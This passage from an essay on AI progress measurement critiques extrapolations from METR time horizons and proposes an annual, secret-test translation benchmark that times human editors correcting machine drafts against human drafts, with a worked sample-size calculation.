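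Success on checkable tasks may also not carry over to other work. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's scale. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios depend on a conversion from another capability index, so they are stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements.

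Correction time could reveal progress that a time horizon doesn't, because a horizon depends only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails. Suppose an AI writes a program that would take a programmer 10 hours, and its version needs 3 hours of repairs. Next year's model produces a version that needs 10 minutes. Both fail the automated test, so the horizon doesn't change, but the second saves the programmer nearly the whole job. Timing the repairs on a sample of failed attempts would measure this improvement.

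### A correction series fit for forecasting

A series that could support forecasts would start with a set of documents covering several languages and kinds of text. Every year, each new system would draft translations of the same documents. The documents would have to stay secret, since systems could otherwise learn them in training. Translated cites research in which leaked test material raised BLEU scores by as much as 30 points. For an adaptive system like ModernMT, the test would also have to use a copy that can't learn from the editors' corrections. Replacing a fifth of the documents each year would limit leaks while keeping enough of the same documents to compare results across years.

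The editors should rotate so that nobody sees the same text twice. Some would return every year and others would be new, which would help separate the effects of practice from changes in the workforce. Paying them by the hour at a constant real rate would keep pay from influencing how carefully they check.

Human drafts, mixed in without labels, would supply the missing finish line:

> gap = time per word on machine drafts − time per word on human drafts

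An invented example shows how the gap removes changes in the editors.

| | Machine drafts | The same human drafts each year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Year 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Correction time on the machine drafts fell by 1.0 second. The human drafts hadn't changed, so the 0.3 seconds saved on them must have come from the editors or their tools, and the systems probably account for the other 0.7. This split is approximate because human drafts usually have fewer errors, so editors who had learned to fix errors faster would save less time on them. Including some machine drafts from year 1 would show whether this happened.

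The organizers would have to decide which human translators set the standard. Translated faced the same question when it counted errors, and it compared Lara with both its median translators and its top 1 percent. Reviewers marked errors in all three sets of translations without knowing which was which. Timing reviewers as they corrected each set would give two human benchmarks, and Lara's correction time would presumably fall to the median translators' level first.

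Some of the drafts should contain planted errors, and independent reviewers should audit a sample of the final texts. A shrinking gap would count as progress only if editors still caught about the same share of planted errors and the finished texts were no worse. The published averages should include sentences that editors left unchanged. Each value should be published with the exact version of the system, which Translated advises buyers to demand from translation software vendors.

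All this is affordable. Each editor would correct both machine and human drafts, so differences in general speed would largely cancel out. Suppose the gap still varies between editors with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds per word. To measure the change from one year to the next with a typical chance error of 0.1 seconds, the organizers would need:

> editors per year = 2 × 0.8² ÷ 0.1² = 128

At two hours each, that comes to 256 hours of work a year for one language pair, less than a tenth of the time people would need to complete 50 new 32-hour tasks for METR.

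Forecasters would then publish their curves, with margins of error, before the next measurement. With 128 editors, the typical chance error in a single year's average gap would be 0.8 ÷ √128 = 0.07 seconds. The straight line and the exponential curve fitted to Translated's values differ by 0.09 seconds in 2023 and 0.20 seconds in 2024. If the gap had followed either curve, a series like this would probably have shown which one by 2024.
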